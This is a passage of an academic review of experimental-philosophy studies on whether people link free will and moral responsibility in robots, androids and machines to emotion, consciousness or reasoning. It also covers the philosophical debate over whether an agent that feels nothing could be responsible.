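The conscious description states outright that the robots experience emotions. The basic emotions scale therefore partly measures whether students accepted a sentence they had just read, much like what psychologists call a manipulation check. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, note that a manipulation and its check are conceptually the same variable. In simulated experiments, they found that using the check as a mediator gives unstable estimates when the manipulation is very effective and the check very accurate. The description in Study 2 was too weak for this instability to be a serious worry, but the path through basic emotions may show little more than that the description worked on students who believed it. The contrast with sensation is less open to this objection, because the description also states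 that the robots see colours.

The strongest path, through Strawsonian emotions, is hard to interpret for another reason. According to the hypothesis, emotions make caring possible, but this scale combines two statements about caring with statements about guilt, shame and other emotions. It therefore can't show that people infer caring from felt emotion. The link might come mostly from either set of statements. Separate results for each set would help to tell which, but the chapter doesn't report them.

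Finally, the analysis can't show that emotion matters more than reasoning when people judge whether someone is free. The researchers left reasoning out because the description hadn't changed people's ratings of it, which is sensible if the aim is to explain the description's effect. But a trial of a drug that lowers blood pressure without changing weight can't show that weight is unimportant for the heart, and the same limit applies here. Leaving reasoning out could also exaggerate the role of emotion. In Study 1, people who thought the robots were conscious also rated their reasoning higher. If ratings of reasoning and emotion also went together in Study 2, some of the effect attributed to emotion may be due to reasoning.

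In the volume edited by Feltz and colleagues, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall write that, if future research supports their findings, people consider emotions more than sensations "or even capacities to deliberate or reason" when judging free will. But they say their results provide only "some support" for the hypothesis, and that it is difficult to know whether people assume that reasoning requires phenomenal consciousness. They also accept that reasoning is crucial for free will, and expect that people would attribute less freedom to a human whose reasoning was severely impaired.

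A better test would vary emotion, sensation and reasoning separately. Nahmias has described work like this, with stories about robots or aliens that have or lack conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. He reports that attributions of free will generally matched attributions of emotion more closely than the other two.

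## How other researchers have answered

Students in Study 2 had to decide for themselves what the phrase "conscious experiences" meant. Sytsma and Snater argue that most people don't use such words the way philosophers do, and that experimenters have therefore misread their answers.

Their argument starts from a conflict between two lines of research. Some experimental philosophers have found that people without philosophical training mostly don't use the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Others, including Shepherd and Nahmias and colleagues, seem to have found that people think free will requires it. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because people can hardly think free will requires something they have no concept of.

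Sytsma and Snater reconcile the findings by appealing to the everyday sense of "conscious" (awake, aware and in control), which has an obvious connection with free will. A participant who reads that a robot isn't conscious may conclude that it doesn't know or control what it is doing, without thinking about feelings.

They checked this against dictionaries. Dictionary.com's definitions of "conscious" include "aware of what one is doing" and "deliberate; intentional", and Merriam-Webster's include "awake". But both dictionaries also list a sense that involves feeling ("known to oneself; felt" and "personally felt", respectively). So the word has the senses Sytsma and Snater need, but the definitions don't show which sense a student has in mind when reading about robots that "actually feel pain".

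### Rating a copy of oneself

Sytsma and Snater also ran a survey, which they posted with their argument in 2021. Their chapter has since come out in a Bloomsbury volume dated 2024, *Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Action* (Bauer 2025 lists its contents in *Hot Off The Press*). The survey details are in their *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*. They recruited people by advertising a free personality test on Google and put the philosophical questions in the same questionnaire. The 886 participants came from over 100 countries and had an average age of 25, and nine in ten had no training in philosophy.

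Each participant imagined that scientists had scanned their body and brain to make a copy of them. For 482 people, the copy was an android with a body that looked the same on the outside and a perfect computer simulation of the brain. The other 404 read about an exact physical copy, built molecule by molecule, which would lack any non-physical soul or mind the original might have. Neither text mentioned consciousness. Participants then rated 25 statements about what the copy would be capable of, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The table gives the average ratings for eight of the statements.

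| The copy would... | Android | Physical copy | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 | 4.48 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 | 4.91 |
| make choices | 4.93 | 5.02 | 4.97 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 | 4.74 |
| be aware of itself | 4.76 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 | 5.64 |

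Participants leaned towards agreeing with almost everything. The physical copy got significantly higher ratings than the android for feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights. The other differences, including the one for free will, were not significant after the researchers corrected for making 25 comparisons.

Participants were also more willing to call the copy responsible than to say it had free will. Sytsma and Snater don't test this difference, but with 886 people a gap of 0.43 points is very unlikely to be chance. The difference fits Nahmias's suggestion that people require less for responsibility than for free will. The evidence is limited, since each rating comes from a single statement, and "responsible for her actions" might mean only that she did them.

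### Which answers go together

The researchers were mainly interested in which statements people treated alike. They used hierarchical cluster analysis, which starts by measuring how far apart each pair of statements is. One of their two measures was Euclidean distance. For statements A and B it is

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

where a₁ and b₁ are the first participant's ratings of the two statements, a₂ and b₂ are the second participant's, and so on. The distance is small when most people gave both statements nearly the same rating. The analysis joins the closest statements into small groups, then joins those into larger groups, until it has built a tree containing all 25. The second measure uses Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores how high the ratings are overall and looks only at whether the people who rated one statement relatively high also did so for the other.

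Sytsma and Snater built two trees with each measure. In all four trees, free will was in a group with being conscious, being aware of oneself and having self-consciousness. Having emotions was closest to having moods. Seeing colours was closest to experiencing sights and sounds, and feeling pain was on a different main branch from both. Pain and colour vision are philosophers' standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so one might expect people who had that concept to treat them alike.

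One of the four trees fits the caring hypothesis better than the others do. In this tree, which combines the Spearman measure with a joining rule called Ward's method, the group containing free will is closest to a group made up of emotions, moods and being alive. Sytsma and Snater call this the strongest sign in their data of a link between free will and emotions, but argue that a link with being alive still fits their own explanation.

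Many participants weren't reading closely. The attention check showed them a list of feelings, with an instruction in the paragraph above to tick only "none of the above". Of the 836 people who reached the check and answered it, 342 passed. This casts only limited doubt on the results, because the answers of people who passed and people who failed differed significantly on only one of the 25 statements, and only for the android. When the researchers built a tree from the answers of the 342 alone, it again grouped free will with consciousness and self-awareness, apart from emotions.

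They found similar results among 102 native English speakers from North America with little or no philosophical training. These people probably resemble the Georgia State students more than the full sample does, though 102 is a small sample for sorting 25 statements.

### What the caring hypothesis can reply

Sytsma and Snater didn't vary whether the copy was conscious or had emotions, so their trees can't show what leads people to attribute free will. Both sides expect free will to be grouped with being conscious and disagree only about what "conscious" means, so that grouping doesn't support one side over the other.

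The distance between free will and emotions is also a poor test of whether people think free will *requires* emotion. Many people would say that a dog feels fear and joy but has no free will. Someone who thinks of the android this way will rate its emotions high and its free will low, which pushes the two statements apart on the tree but is consistent with the caring hypothesis. People who grant the android free will but deny it emotions are a problem for the hypothesis. Neither measure of distance distinguishes these two groups, so counting the second group would be a more direct test.

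Nahmias and colleagues can also accept that people treat pain and colour vision differently. They acknowledge that it is controversial whether the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness fits ordinary thinking. Their hypothesis gives a special role to emotion but not to colour vision, so it doesn't require people to have one concept that covers both.

But the last step of Nahmias, Allen and Loveall's argument is that feeling joy or disappointment requires phenomenal consciousness. If ordinary people lack that concept, only philosophers would take this step, and the surveys can support at most the claim that people link free will to emotion. It would be a separate question whether people think an emotion has to be felt, or would also count a state that merely works like fear.

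Study 2 gives Nahmias and colleagues some evidence against Sytsma and Snater's reading, because describing the robots as conscious didn't detectably raise ratings of reasoning and reflection. If students had taken "conscious" to mean aware and in control, they would probably also have rated the conscious robots as better at planning and at evaluating their own behaviour.

Sytsma and Snater could answer that the free will scale itself includes questions about control, so their reading could directly explain the small rise in free will ratings. The mediation analysis counts against this answer because it traced the rise through emotion, but its margins of error are too wide to rule the answer out. An experiment could avoid the problem by never using the word "conscious" and saying only that the robots do, or don't, feel happy, afraid or sorry.

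It would also help to use characters other than robots. Nahmias and colleagues mention their own studies with alien lifeforms, which most people seem to assume are conscious and free. A story about unfeeling aliens would therefore contradict people's assumptions, whereas one about unfeeling robots mostly confirms them.

### Influence in the other direction

According to the caring hypothesis, people first decide whether a robot has feelings and then, partly for that reason, whether it is free. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020), Björnsson and Joshua Shepherd, who invented Sal, tested whether judgments about freedom also influence judgments about feelings. They described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. They told some participants that it works deterministically, so that the same inputs would always produce exactly the same behaviour,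 and others that it works indeterministically and could behave differently each time. They didn't tell participants whether the machine felt anything.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the machine probably had a conscious mental life, described as consciously seeing colours, experiencing emotions and making decisions. The deterministic machine averaged 2.54 and the indeterministic one 4.17. People already tend to doubt that a deterministic machine makes decisions, so mentioning decisions might have produced the difference. In a second study, the researchers left decisions out of the description, and the averages were 2.71 and 3.98.

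In a third study, they also asked about free will, moral responsibility and other aspects of agency. A separate set of participants read either that the machine's makers could predict and control what it did or that they couldn't.

| Rating | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| Free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
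| Moral responsibility | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

Determinism again lowered ratings of consciousness, though by much less than before. To find out why, Björnsson and Shepherd compared many models of which ratings influence which, scoring each on its fit to the data and its simplicity. The comparison favoured models in which determinism affects consciousness ratings only indirectly, through one or more judgements about agency, such as whether the machine has free will or deliberates. They also found very strong evidence that ratings of free will and consciousness are directly linked, but couldn't establish the direction of influence.

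Study 2's mediation analysis assumes that beliefs about emotion affect beliefs about free will. Pauketat and colleagues later found influence in both directions with their imaginary assistant, and Björnsson and Shepherd's results also suggest that a belief about how a machine acts can change beliefs about what it feels.

Participants rated the controllable machine's free will one point lower than the uncontrollable machine's, but rated the two about equally conscious. A change in beliefs about free will is therefore not always enough to change beliefs about consciousness. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that determinism may undermine agency more thoroughly than control by the makers does. They also admit that their statements were complicated, and that participants may have answered all of them from one general impression of how much of an agent the machine was.

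Control by the makers changed ratings of free will but had no significant effect on ratings of moral responsibility. The same was true of a description in Study 2, though its effect on free will was much smaller. Determinism lowered both ratings, so only some descriptions affected the two judgements differently.

Björnsson and Shepherd's results also help explain why learning made no difference in either of Nahmias and colleagues' studies. People may care about whether a machine could have acted differently, and they couldn't tell this from either description, because a robot could be deterministic whether it learned or was preprogrammed.

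### Could an agent that feels nothing be responsible?

Even if ordinary people do think that a being without feelings can't be free or responsible, they could be wrong. Two philosophers have argued opposite sides of whether responsibility requires feelings.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team of computer scientists and philosophers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent, and who can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler defines a moral agent, roughly, as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler argues that the robot could have all four capacities that moral agency requires.

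1. **Action.** To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. These needn't feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without any accompanying experience.
2. **Moral concepts.** The robot wouldn't know what pain is like from the inside. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad, and it could apply the concept correctly.
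3. **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The robot could notice that one way home would injure a bystander, count this against taking that route, and choose another.
4. **Moral understanding.** The robot could explain why an action is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

The fourth capacity is the hardest to defend. Carissa Véliz argues that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to understand why hurting people matters. Semler replies that people's moral understanding depends less on their own experience than it seems to. Having been sad doesn't teach someone what depression is like, and people can see that harming an octopus is wrong without any idea of how an octopus suffers. But as Semler concedes, everyone in these examples has felt something, so the examples can't show that a being that had never felt anything would understand. Semler claims that the burden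 of proof now lies with those who think a little experience makes the difference.

Semler also considers an objection close to the caring hypothesis, that an agent without consciousness can't care about morality and so can't act for moral reasons. Semler replies that the robot could want other people to be well off, and this desire could guide its actions. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying selfish desires would bring it no pleasure. Semler accepts that it wouldn't care in the sense of imagining how others feel and being moved by that.

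Nahmias and colleagues already allow that such a being could have motives, but deny that anything would matter to it. The disagreement is therefore about whether things have to matter to an agent in this felt way. Semler grants that philosophers who consider emotion central to responsibility won't be convinced.

In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) sides with Nahmias, Allen and Loveall. A zombie, in this debate, is an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no phenomenal consciousness. Levy argues that zombies can do everything humans can, including whatever is enough to make humans responsible, so responsibility can't require phenomenal consciousness. Madva objects that this argument is circular. If feeling something is part of blaming, forgiving and apologising, as Strawson's account suggests, zombies can't do them.

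Madva supports this with the case of Zed, who occasionally stops experiencing anything but goes on acting like himself. During one of these episodes he tells a close friend, with tears in his eyes, how deeply sorry he is. Madva expects the friend would feel cheated after learning the truth, and doubts that Zed has apologised at all. In another example, Vera behaves normally, but blame gives her the pleasant feeling that other people get from praise, and praise stings. Madva's intuition is that she is less responsible for acting badly than other people are.

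The case of Zed shows that feeling matters to the worth of an apology, but not that it matters to responsibility. If Zed had stolen his friend's wallet during a bout, for reasons he would act on at any other time, it is much less clear that the friend should excuse him. Madva doubts that every responsible action requires a particular feeling. The claim is that only a being with the capacity to feel can be responsible for anything, and Zed's case can't test that because he has feelings most of the time. Vera's case is more relevant but, as Madva admits, harder to imagine, because it is unclear how someone who enjoyed blame could grow up to behave normally.

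Neither philosopher discusses Nahmias and colleagues' experiments. Madva's article came out before their chapter, and Semler cites neither the chapter nor Shepherd's survey. Madva does cite Shepherd as evidence that most people think a being without feelings can't be responsible. They feel, in Madva's words, that it has no "skin in the game" of morality. This view is very close to the caring hypothesis. But Shepherd gave no figures for responsibility, and Study 2 found no detectable effect on responsibility, so the evidence that people hold this view is weaker than Madva supposed.

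Better surveys wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute. Madva thinks both sides eventually rely on intuition: Levy argues that phenomenal consciousness doesn't matter because it makes no difference to what anyone can do, while his opponents are sure that it matters and conclude that it must make a difference. Semler's conclusion is also about moral agency, not free will. Someone could accept that an unfeeling robot deserves blame and still deny that it is free, but they would have to give up the standard definition of free will.
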